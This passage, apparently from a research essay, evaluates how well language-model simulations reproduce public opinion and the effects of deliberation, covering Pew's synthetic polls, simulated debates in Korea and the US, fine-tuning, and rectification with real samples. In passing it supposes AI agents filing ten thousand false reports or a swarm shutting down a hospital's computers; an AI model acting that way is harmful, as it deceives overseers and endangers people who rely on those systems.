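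If the average is 12 points for all questions and 12 for the familiar ones, it must be about 12 for the rest too. Rounding leaves a little room. Suppose the true figures were 12.5 for all 300 questions and 11.5 for the 120 familiar ones. The other 180 would then have an average error of

$$\frac{300 \times 12.5 - 120 \times 11.5}{180} \approx 13.2$$

Even in the case most favourable to the third premise, the error was less than two points larger on questions Pew had never asked than on those it had, which is a small difference next to an error of 12 points.

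Several of the largest misses concerned subjects that had been in the news for years. Some of the examples below come from Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026):

| Answer | Subject | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are clear solutions to most big issues facing the country | Familiar | 56% | 25% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | Familiar | 11% | 0% |
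| India has been getting stronger in recent years | Familiar | 30% | 88% |
| "Keeps his promises" describes Trump not at all well | Familiar | 40% | 3% |
| Immigration officers may cover their faces | Partly after the cutoff | 38% | 17% |
| Approve of the strikes on Iran | After the cutoff | 36% | 48% |

Pew chose these examples because they were striking, so they can't show how common such errors are. They do show that a model can fail badly on a topic that long predates its training cutoff. Americans have argued about abortion for more than fifty years, and Pew has polled them on it many times, but the average error across the four answer options, from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases, was 10.5 points. The simulation got the overall balance about right, with 62% for legal abortion and 37% against, compared with actual figures of 60% and 39%. But it put most of the people with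 absolute views into the milder options.

Opinion on abortion might have moved after the model's training data ended, but it is implausible that a tenth of the country came to favour a total ban within a few months. An error like this is transfer error, which more recent training data would probably not remove.

These results don't rule out that a question's newness reduces accuracy. Pew did not choose its new questions to match its old ones in subject or difficulty, and the new ones may have been easier in other respects, as the wholly new questions in Baltimore were. A question Pew had asked before may also concern something that changed greatly after the cutoff, such as Trump's approval. The study shows that this way of simulating Americans was inaccurate in early 2026, but not how much of the inaccuracy comes from the model's lack of information about recent months.

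### What a model that stands still must get wrong

Some error after the cutoff is unavoidable, and its minimum size is easy to calculate. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the real shares at two dates after the cutoff, and let *m* be the simulated share. Without new information the simulated share stays the same, apart from random variation, so

$$\frac{|m-p_1| + |m-p_2|}{2} \ge \frac{|p_1-p_2|}{2}$$

The average error over the two dates is at least half of the opinion shift between them, however good the model is.

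American opinion of data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, shifted quickly in 2026. Pew Research Center first surveyed Americans about them in January. Its report *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) found that 39% considered them mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good, while a quarter of adults had heard nothing about them. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that by August, 54% considered them mostly bad for the environment.

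A simulation that gave the same answer for both surveys would be off by at least 7.5 points on average. An answer of 46.5% would miss by 7.5 points each time, and an answer that was exactly right in January would be 15 points too low in August. Trump's approval moved by only 3 points between the two surveys that Pew simulated, so a fixed answer there would be off by at least 1.5 points on average. The actual errors averaged 10.5 points.

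The simulation also misjudged how much people had heard about data centers, but probably not because it was out of date. In the January survey, 94% of simulated respondents had heard "a little", compared with 49% of real ones, and only 3% had heard nothing, compared with 26%. Data centers were getting more attention, so a model with knowledge ending in mid-2025 should have overestimated the share who had heard nothing, but this one underestimated it. The average error was 30 points, even though the question required only the general knowledge that many people don't follow the news.

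### A comparison that would isolate the cutoff

Researchers could isolate the effect of the cutoff by comparing one model's answers with human surveys from before and after that date, keeping the questions, the population and the way of describing people the same. The series on Trump's approval does this with one question. If the training data end in August 2025, the simulated 46% is off by an average of 5 points over the four surveys up to then and 9 points over the three that followed.

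A weakness of this design is that the model's answer hardly changes between the dates, so the result depends entirely on how public opinion happened to move. If Trump's approval had risen to 46% again by April, the simulation would have looked more accurate after the cutoff than before it. Researchers would need to average over many questions, on which opinion moved in different directions, to learn much about the model.

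The before-and-after comparison also can't be used for an event like the war with Iran, since there is no earlier survey about a war that hadn't begun. For such questions researchers can compare two versions of a model, with an earlier and a later cutoff, and check whether the later one has an advantage specifically on events between the two dates. Let *E* be the average absolute error. The effect of the additional data is

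$$D = [E_{\text{early}}(\text{between}) - E_{\text{late}}(\text{between})] - [E_{\text{early}}(\text{before}) - E_{\text{late}}(\text{before})]$$

The first bracket is the later model's advantage on questions about events between the cutoffs. The second is its advantage on questions about older matters, which both models had data on, and measures its general improvement. Suppose the earlier model is off by 15 points on events between the cutoffs and the later model by 10, while their errors on older matters are 12 and 9 points. The later model is then 5 points better on events between the cutoffs, but 3 of those points reflect general improvement, so only 2 come from having data on those events.

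One result in Pew's January survey looks like such an effect. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023, then as an independent, and endorsed Trump in August 2024. He became Trump's health secretary in February 2025. In the survey, 74% of Republicans viewed him favourably. Opus 4.6, whose data include his first months in the cabinet, estimated 85%. GPT-5.1, whose data end shortly after the endorsement, estimated that 63% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. GPT-5.1's older cutoff is a natural explanation, because most writing about him by then described an opponent of the Republican Party, though Pew reports the result as a difference between models.

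This still compares two companies' products, which differ in far more than their training cutoffs. GPT-5.1 also did better on masks, for which its data were even older. Pew could make a proper comparison fairly cheaply by running the same surveys through a later Anthropic model whose training data include the winter of 2025–26, and checking whether the errors on immigration enforcement shrink more than those on abortion.

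An older study comes close to the before-and-after design, although its purpose was different. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 vote in the place of real participants in American election surveys, they covered the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. The Republican share of the two-party vote was:

| Election | Survey participants | GPT-3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
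| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | −4.5 |
| 2020, after the cutoff | 41.2% | 47.2% | +6.0 |

The largest error was for 2020, the election after the cutoff, but it wasn't much larger than the error for 2016, even though GPT-3's training data included years of commentary on the 2016 election. On individual votes, the model agreed with the participants slightly more often in 2020 than in the earlier years. Three elections are too few to measure an effect of this size. 2020 was also an easy test of a new event, because one candidate was the sitting president and most voters supported the same party as four years before.

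### What earlier models anticipated

The best evidence against the third premise comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, an event with almost no recent precedent. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used a version of GPT-3 trained on text up to October 2019, before anyone had identified COVID-19. The model answered questions about the pandemic in the roles of American liberals and conservatives, and the researchers compared its answers with real surveys. The simulated difference between the two groups went in the same direction as the real one in 84% of cases, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

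Kozlowski and colleagues also had the simulated respondents explain their answers. Much of the division reflected appeals to freedom, safety and trust in institutions, which liberals and conservatives had weighed differently for decades. They conclude that the politics of the pandemic largely followed from the ideological divisions of 2019. If so, the model could simulate opinion on lockdowns without any record of it, because its training data already contained the reasons people would use.

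The result is impressive for such an old model, but the standard was lenient. Many pandemic policies restrict what people may do, and simply assuming that conservatives will like new restrictions less than liberals do would also get many of the directions right. A model can get the direction right and still be wrong about the size of the gap or the share of the public in favour. Judged the same way, Pew's simulation would score perfectly on the four statements about Iran and both questions about immigration officers, because it always put the correct party ahead, yet its estimates for the whole public were off by 10 to 21 points on all six.

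*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. On issues such as abortion bans and the Supreme Court, the model reproduced the pattern of opinion from left to right well, with correlations typically above 0.85. But it got even the direction wrong on American involvement in the war in Ukraine, which began in February 2022, some months after the model's data ended.

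ChatGPT's simulated liberals were more reluctant than its simulated conservatives to support US involvement in the war in Ukraine, as liberals had been over Iraq. In the real survey, liberals were more willing than conservatives. Sanders and colleagues describe this error as overgeneralizing to issues that arose after training. The model had plenty of training material on how Americans divide over foreign wars, but that material led to the wrong prediction.

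Both studies used models that are long out of date, so neither shows how large a current model's errors would be. A more capable model might have accounted for the fact that a Republican president launched the Iraq war and that Russia became a partisan subject after 2016. The studies are still useful because they show that extrapolating from old party lines to a new event worked for the pandemic but failed for Ukraine.

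### When party lines carry over to a new event

The most likely reason for the difference is that the parties' past positions were a better guide to opinion on pandemic rules than on Ukraine. Pandemic rules set public safety against individual freedom, a conflict on which the parties already had known positions. On Ukraine, a Democratic president was sending aid and a growing number of prominent Republicans opposed him, so voters who followed their own side's politicians took positions that would not be expected from the record of earlier wars.

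Old party divisions should carry over to a new event when it raises a familiar conflict of values and party leaders take the side their voters' values already favour. If either condition fails, the divisions can shift or even reverse. Pew Research Center notes that Democrats and Republicans switched places in their opinion of Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. They switched because a person whom the two parties saw very differently had come to represent Twitter, not because the platform suddenly raised a new conflict of values.

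Even when the parties take the expected sides, their members may be divided, which was the problem with the questions about Iran. A Republican president had started a war, and a model extrapolating from earlier wars would correctly predict that most Republicans supported him. But about a third of Republicans did not support the strikes, and the model could not have inferred from the parties' past positions that this share would be a third rather than a tenth. Estimating a share requires knowing how united each party is, which can change within weeks even though the parties' basic positions last for years.

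Party lines carry over most reliably in elections for office, because the ballot names the parties. Verasight, which has a commercial interest in polls outperforming simulations, tested simulations on 14 Senate races of 2026 and reports an average error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. With only 14 races, a few unusual ones could account for the 1.9-point difference. How each state voted in 2024 might explain most of the simulation's accuracy, so measuring what the simulation added would require comparing it with a forecast based only on those votes.

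Whistleblowing in AI swarms meets neither condition for now. The conflict is unfamiliar, and the cashier from Arkansas may have no cue from her party to follow. A prominent Republican could supply one in a speech after an incident, and within weeks the party's voters might hold a view that nobody could have predicted from anything written before the speech.

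## Whether models reproduce the changes that deliberation brings

Even a simulation that matched current opinion exactly would have to estimate how a briefing and a discussion would change that opinion. To do this, researchers usually have simulated respondents debate one another, then ask them the survey question again. The most thorough test of this method comes from KAIST, a South Korean university, and builds on an older finding about how simulated debates end.

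### Drift towards the model's own position

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) simulated debates between Republicans and Democrats about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, every agent privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. Some debates included an extra agent whose prompt said only that it was an American, to show the model's own leaning. This agent's ratings hardly changed, and the partisans' ratings moved towards them. When the extra agent leaned to one side, the ratings of the partisan on the other side moved the most.

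The simulated partisans drifted in the same direction without the extra agent, so that agent can't have caused the drift. Simulated Republicans paired with other Republicans also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk together. To test the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues trained an open model on 2,000 answers it had given in the role of a partisan. The agents kept the same descriptions but now drifted towards the model's new leaning.

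Later work with other models suggests the same. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), simulated Republicans gradually shifted towards a neutral position while Democrats and neutral agents changed little. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that agents typically reached a consensus that depended far more on the subject and the model's biases than on their initial opinions. If simulated publics behave like this, a researcher could learn the result of the deliberation just by asking the model the question directly.

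### A debate with the other speakers removed

The KAIST study, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, begins by simulating present opinion. Chaemin Jang and colleagues described 640 Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and had six models answer eight policy questions in their place. The researchers took the questions from two national surveys and reduced each to a choice between two positions.

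The shares simulated by the main model, GPT-6-sol, differed from the human ones by 31 points on average. Where the surveys showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, the simulation matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed a tie in the other 10, which is about as accurate as chance. The other models were off by 23 to 31 points. Adding a life story to each simulated person's demographic traits made no difference, and neither did restoring the surveys' original answer options.

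Jang and colleagues then put these simulated people into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, with the whole discussion so far in its prompt. Before the debate and after each round, it also answered a private survey that was kept out of the discussion. Between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides, and most groups went from an even split to a clear majority. The changes looked like persuasion, because the agents replied to one another's points and did so increasingly as the debate went on.

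As a control, the researchers ran the same rooms with each agent's prompt containing only its own earlier turns. Each agent still spoke three times. If other speakers' arguments were changing the agents' positions, removing them should leave the rooms close to an even split. The table gives the share supporting one of the two positions, with the final room counts converted to percentages. It omits one of the eight questions because almost every simulated person had picked the same side.

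| Question | Human survey | Simulated survey | After debate, from 50% | After monologue, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 42% | 33% |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 58% | 79% | 93% | 97% |
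| Tax benefits before cash for families | 56% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Easier home loans before housing quotas | 53% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

For five of the six models, the rooms ended in nearly the same place whether or not there were other speakers, differing by less than half an agent per room on average. Only Qwen-3.8-flash showed a difference that might be larger. The debates ended on the side that most simulated people had picked in the first survey. To fill three seats on the unpopular side, the researchers had to choose agents that had given an unusual answer for that model. As those agents produced more text, many reverted to the model's usual answer.

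The control shows that most of the movement would have happened without other speakers, but it doesn't rule out that they had some influence. Most rooms ended almost unanimous, which left little space for a difference between debate and monologue. On penalties for polluters, the one question that had divided the simulated people, the two conditions ended 9 points apart. Individual rooms also differed a little more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue.

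People also change their minds on their own, as some of the writers in the experiment by Li and colleagues did before any discussion. An agent that changes its position without hearing from anyone may therefore still be behaving like a person. But a simulated debate is supposed to show what exchanging arguments adds, and here it added very little.

How many agents change sides also depends heavily on a detail of the prompt. When the researchers added a line to the first speaking turn telling the agent which side it had picked in the survey, the share that changed sides fell from 40–49% to 0–15%, depending on the model. With GPT-6-sol it fell from 48% to zero. Both prompts seem reasonable, so a researcher who has no human deliberation to compare with can't tell which result is closer to how the public would respond.

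### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered a survey before receiving any information, another after presentations and study materials, and a final one after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, choosing them to match the panel's initial opinion, sex and age. Each prompt gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

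The figures below are the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue | After discussion, fictional plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
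| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 43.2 |

After discussion, the simulated panels from all six models had a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming in five models, but the real panel's support rose slightly at that stage. During the discussion, support in the real panel stayed practically constant, while it fell by 18 points in two of the simulations and rose by more than 10 in one. Assuming that the real panel's first answers would not change would have given a final error of 2.2 points, compared with 10.1 for the best simulated debate.

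The models did better at ordering groups. Where two groups of real people differed by more than five points in the first survey, the agents put them in the right order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. The 640 simulated Koreans had done no better than chance on such differences, probably in part because their descriptions left out political party. But the agents' average error within groups was still between 10 and 32 points.

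The steady share in favour of resuming also leaves out the undecided members of the real panel, whose share fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation mainly led undecided people to form an opinion. When Jang and colleagues let the agents reserve judgement, the undecided share also fell in every model, but the models differed widely in how large it was at the start. It ranged from 11% to 67% before the debate and from 0% to 27% afterwards.

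### What a failure on an old case can show

The Shin-Kori poll took place long before any of these models' training cutoffs. When Jang and colleagues asked which option the panel had recommended, all six models correctly answered that it was resuming construction. An accurate simulation would therefore have proved little, since a model could have been repeating a result it had learned. The failure is harder to excuse because the simulated citizens ended up on the other side even though the models had the right answer.

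The researchers also reran the poll with an invented name for the plant, to check whether the models' knowledge of the real case was distorting the results. No model came more than two points closer to the panel. Three moved further away, and GPT-6-luna's final error grew from 14 points to 41. Recognizing the real case may have made those three models' simulations more accurate. If so, they may be less accurate on questions that have no known result.

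Koreans had argued about nuclear power for years before Shin-Kori, so the case doesn't test a new issue, and the models had presumably learned from a great deal of text opposing nuclear power. On whistleblowing in AI swarms, a model may have no strong leaning to drift towards, so its errors could be smaller or just less predictable. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because their discussion was much thinner than a three-day session with experts, moderators and time for questions, and five traits are a very limited description of a person. Even so, this inexpensive procedure failed on a case where the models had the advantage of hindsight.

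### A second real poll

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. It simulated each participant from their demographic traits and party, and focused on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether those people know enough. After deliberating, the real participants were 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

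The five models failed in three ways. Hostility rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1. It fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, five to seven times as much as among people. It barely changed with DeepSeek V3. A government relying on GPT-5.1 would conclude that deliberation increases hostility, while one relying on Llama would greatly overestimate how much deliberation reduces it. DeepSeek came closest to the human result because people's answers to these five questions had barely changed.

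The simulated respondents had only read the briefing, whereas the real ones had also met and talked for days, which may explain some of the difference in results. Simulated answers also change for reasons unrelated to the briefing. When Wali and Tayyab replaced it with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. If any long text has this effect, the political content raised GPT-5.1's hostility by 1.25 points and lowered Gemini's by 0.61. Without such a control, researchers would attribute the whole change to deliberation.

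For the Shin-Kori reactors and for hostility between American parties, assuming no change would have been more accurate than nearly every simulation. A simulation of deliberation ought to beat that assumption, which isn't a reliable forecasting rule because, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, large net changes are not unusual in deliberative polls. Real people's average answers barely moved on either subject, so these two comparisons provide little evidence about how the models would do on questions where deliberation changes opinion a lot.

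### Why a good discussion proves little

Simulated discussions can resemble good human ones without producing similar changes of opinion. In the KAIST debates, rooms where no agent changed its mind scored at least as high for justification, respect and responsiveness as rooms where 47% of agents did. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a similar contrast across 1,980 runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. On an automated 0-to-4 score of discussion quality, groups of five agents averaged 2.94 and people in a European deliberative poll averaged 2.98.

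Flechtner's measure of what deliberation achieves is the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers developed for citizens' assemblies. It doesn't reward agreement. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants *i* and *j*, let *cᵢⱼ* be the correlation between their ratings and *rᵢⱼ* the correlation between their rankings, and let *n* be the number of pairs. Then

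$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i<j} |c_{ij} - r_{ij}|$$

Two people whose views on the considerations correlate at 0.8 but whose policy rankings correlate at only 0.3 get an index of 0. If their rankings also correlated at 0.8, the index would be 1. Two opponents can also score 1 if they disagree about the policies exactly as much as about the considerations.

Human deliberation raised the index by 0.099 on average. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised it by about 0.029, and the gain varied greatly by topic. It was largest for a plan to replace a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and was negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for begging in Uppsala, Sweden. The model groups started with a third of the diversity of opinion found in the human groups, and their views spread slightly further apart during discussion, while people's views moved closer together.

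The agents in the main experiment had no assigned personalities, so their similarity is unsurprising. In a pilot with 60 deliberations, Flechtner gave agents value profiles drawn from real participants' answers. Their opinions were more diverse than the human ones, but the index still didn't rise. People had mostly moved closer on which policies they preferred, whereas the agents moved closer only on the considerations, and their policy rankings stayed as far apart as before.

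### Agents that listen too much or too little

The KAIST agents also gave other speakers' arguments less weight than their own. In one test, each agent read the same argument against its position under different source labels. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant.

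Other researchers find the opposite problem, that agents agree too readily. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents were on average more than 80% susceptible to the group's opinion, according to a standard model of social influence. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used agents to recreate 100 human groups that had worked on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's first answer. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups when the model ran in its ordinary chat mode and 96% when the same model reasoned before replying.

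Shao also hid the other agents' messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so the agents had been following one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, because each agent reached much the same answer by itself. The same model can therefore appear to be influenced too much by other agents or hardly at all, depending on which mode it runs in. Agreement also didn't mean the answer was right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words, the reasoning groups still agreed 99% of the time, but 74% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer.

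### More favourable results

The most encouraging evidence involves models trained on human discussions. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans in groups of four discussing 107 controversial topics, such as euthanasia and astrology. Each person chatted with the other three in turn and privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after these chats. They then built a digital twin of each participant and reran the discussions with the twins.

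Among people, the standard deviation of opinion within a group fell by 0.10 on average. Among twins run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it fell by 0.34, so their opinions converged far too readily. After fine-tuning on transcripts from other groups, the drop was 0.06, slightly less than among people. Fine-tuning also helped on 32 topics that Chuang and colleagues had excluded from the training, and it worked for two other small models. This is a success in extrapolation, since some of what the models learned about how Americans respond to one another carried over to other subjects.

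However, the success concerns how much opinions converge, while a reflective view depends on where they end up. If four people start at 2, 3, 4 and 5, they might finish at 3, 3, 4 and 4 or at 1, 1, 2 and 2. The spread shrinks equally in both cases, but the average stays at 3.5 in the first and falls to 1.5 in the second. Errors in predicting individual changes of opinion also remained after training, and they were larger when the twins continued from their own simulated conversation than from the real one. The held-out topics came from established surveys, so they were not new questions, and every twin started with a real person's opinion and written reasons.

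Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, also report that fine-tuned models can feasibly stand in for individuals. Participants in Britain, in groups of three to five, each wrote an opinion on a political issue and then criticized a consensus statement drafted by another model. The researchers argue that a representative needn't use the same words as the person, provided that the group's final statement is worth as much to its members. This standard is sensible, but it assumes that real people's preferences are available to measure the statement against. The participants never read one another's opinions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to other people's arguments.

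### Using simulated debate to find arguments

Jang and colleagues advise against using simulated debate to predict what a public would conclude, but they see promise in using it to find arguments and perspectives for people to examine. Their agents each gave about two distinct reasons in the first turn and about four by the end, when roughly three quarters had given reasons for both sides. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) similarly argues for letting models answer freely, because they can then produce arguments and counterarguments that no researcher could have listed beforehand as answer options.

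This use requires much less of the simulation, because it doesn't matter how many agents make an argument or whether hearing it changes their minds as it would change people's. This use also largely avoids the argument's fourth premise, that nobody can recognize a good result without asking people. Readers can judge whether an argument makes sense by thinking about it, but they can't check a simulated share of 62% that way. Someone preparing rules for AI swarms might read that an agent could file ten thousand false reports in an afternoon, and see that the rules have to deal with this, regardless of whether a person or a model thought of it.

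The list of arguments has to include the ones that matter to people, and reading it won't reveal what is missing. Jang and colleagues couldn't test whether it does, because the surveys they used as benchmarks record opinions without the reasons behind them. Researchers could test this with transcripts of a real citizens' panel. If the citizens made 40 distinct arguments and the simulation found 30 of them, it would have covered 75%, and researchers could check who made the other ten. Simulations may miss arguments where a conflict is sharpest, since Flechtner found that agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated on a shared one.

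A debate may not be the best way to produce the list of arguments. Positions were at least as well justified in the sealed monologues as in the debates, and asking a model to list every argument it can would take even less computation. Officials would also have to avoid counting how often each argument appears, because the counts would imply a claim about public opinion that the simulation can't support. For whistleblowing in AI swarms, they could use the arguments to draft a briefing for a real panel and ask its members what the draft left out.

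## Whether recent news or a small human sample repairs the failure

If a simulated public fails because its model lacks data, an obvious remedy is to supply it. Researchers can put recent news in the prompt, train the model on other surveys, give it each person's earlier answers, or correct its estimate with a few real answers to the question at hand. Each remedy requires more data on human opinion than the one before.

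### News and web search

Suppose an AI swarm shuts down a hospital's computers, and a researcher adds news reports about it to the prompt for the cashier from Arkansas. The model now has information about what happened, but not about how people like her judged it. She might conclude that agents need protection when they report on their swarm, or that nobody should run swarms at all. Quotes from politicians she trusts would help narrow down her likely view, and a poll would help more, but the model would then be relying on human survey data.

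Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) had an early success with news in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They trained copies of BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, each on a week of coronavirus news from one outlet, such as Fox News or The New York Times. Each copy then completed sentences based on survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was necessary. They scored each answer by dividing its probability, including synonyms, by its probability in the original BERT.

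Chu and colleagues compared these scores with surveys from the spring of 2020, in which people named their main source of news. Across outlets and questions, the scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of respondents giving each answer, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. The news helped, but the researchers still needed real survey results to convert the scores into predicted shares, and those predictions were off by roughly 23 points.

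In more recent tests, adding information to the prompt of a far more capable model made little difference. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated members of a survey panel that ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, and told some of these digital twins the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, the accuracy score stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever the prompt included, and it varied just as little with two other models. The models usually recognized the dates and events when asked about them, so they hadn't simply missed the information.

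In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer as the chief financial officers of public companies, who rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100 in a regular survey. With a description of the company, the model's answers accounted for 9.5% of the variation in the real ratings. With web search as well, they accounted for 9.6%.

Neither test shows how news would affect the models' answers about events after their training cutoff. The training data already covered the pandemic and most of the economic events the financial officers had reacted to, so the news may have added little. A direct test would compare a human survey about an event after the cutoff with the models' answers, both with and without news in the prompt.

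Pew's results on Iran suggest that a simulation given perfect news would still make large errors, because most of the excess Republican support in the simulation seemed to come from a general tendency to make Republicans too loyal to Trump.

### Training on other surveys

Fine-tuning on surveys does supply human opinion, but about other questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the shares of 22 population groups that gave each answer. The training adjusts the model to reduce the gap between the human shares *pₖ* and the model's probabilities *qₖ*, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

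$$D = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

This is 0 when the two match and very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. The training therefore directly penalizes bunching, at least on the questions it includes.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, included this method in a comparison because it had worked on unseen surveys and groups, but their results are less favourable. They simulated answers to three questions: what people had eaten in a day, whether they live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The errors below are percentages of the true average answer, so they can't be compared with the percentage-point errors above.

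| Information the model had | Calories eaten | Standard of living | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the person only | 88% | 48% | 31% |
| Training on other surveys | 181% | 45% | 33% |
| Training on earlier waves of the same survey | 7% | 34% | 63% |

Training on other surveys hardly changed the error on the two opinion questions. It doubled the error on calories, perhaps because that question requires a list of foods and the training had used only multiple-choice questions.

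The last row shows whether training carries over to a later wave of the same survey. It did for calories, which the earlier wave had also asked about, but repeating each person's previous answer worked about as well. The other two questions were new in the final wave, and errors on them remained large. This suggests that fine-tuning helps a model more with a new date than with a new question, though three questions and small or cheap models are too little to establish a general rule. In Baltimore, too, fine-tuning had only partially improved the simulation.

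### A person's own earlier answers

Graham and colleagues obtained much better results when the prompt included a financial officer's own past ratings. They simulated 6,075 answers given between 2002 and 2025:

| Earlier ratings in the prompt | Variation in real ratings accounted for |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1 to 3 | 33% |
| More than 3 | 49% |

The past ratings also reduced bunching. Within a calendar quarter, the simulated ratings had about 25% of the real spread among officers answering for the first time and 90% among those with a history. The model did more than repeat the last rating, since its predictions still helped after the researchers accounted for that rating.

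However, all these earlier ratings were answers to the same question. They help the model follow a person's opinion from one quarter to the next, so they are a promising remedy when opinions shift. They can't help in this way with whistleblowing in AI swarms, because the cashier has never answered a question about it. Graham and colleagues expect their twins to get worse if the real officers stop answering, and warn that past patterns may not hold in a new economic situation.

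A person's answers to other questions can help predict their answer to a new one if they are relevant enough. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality test, using a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as using everything known about the person, and using demographic traits alone worked worse.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, the study of a Mandarin-language survey mentioned above, gave models 28 of a Taiwanese respondent's answers and had them predict 14 others. Every hidden question was closely related to at least one of the 28. The prompt also included the distribution of answers in the whole population, to give the model realistic base rates. This is fair in a test of whether a model can tell individuals apart, but nobody has that distribution for a new question, and estimating it is the purpose of a simulated public.

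### Correcting the simulation with real answers

The remaining remedy is to ask some people the new question. Rectification corrects a simulated estimate with the errors it makes on a small sample of real people, in four steps:

1. Simulate an answer for everyone in a large sample that represents the population.
2. Put the question to a small random sample of real people, and simulate their answers too.
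3. Subtract each person's simulated answer from their real one.
4. Add the average difference to the simulated share from the first step.

Let *m* be the simulated share in favour in the large sample, *mₙ* the simulated share among the *n* people in the small sample, and *h* the share of those people who really are in favour. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = m + (h - m_n)$$

Suppose a simulation puts support for protecting AI whistleblowers at 60%. The government then asks 100 people, and their answers compare with the simulated ones as follows:

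| | Really in favour | Really against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated in favour | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Simulated against | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The simulation predicted 62% support among these 100 people, but 48% are in favour, so it was 14 points too high. Subtracting 14 points from its 60% prediction for the whole public gives a corrected estimate of 46%. This is lower than the sample's 48% because the simulation predicted slightly more support among these 100 people than among the public as a whole.

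The correction works on average however biased the model is. If the simulation had been 20 points higher for everyone, both *m* and *mₙ* would have risen by 20 points, and the estimate would still be 46%. It requires only that the 100 people are a random sample of the population and that the researcher simulates everyone in the same way.

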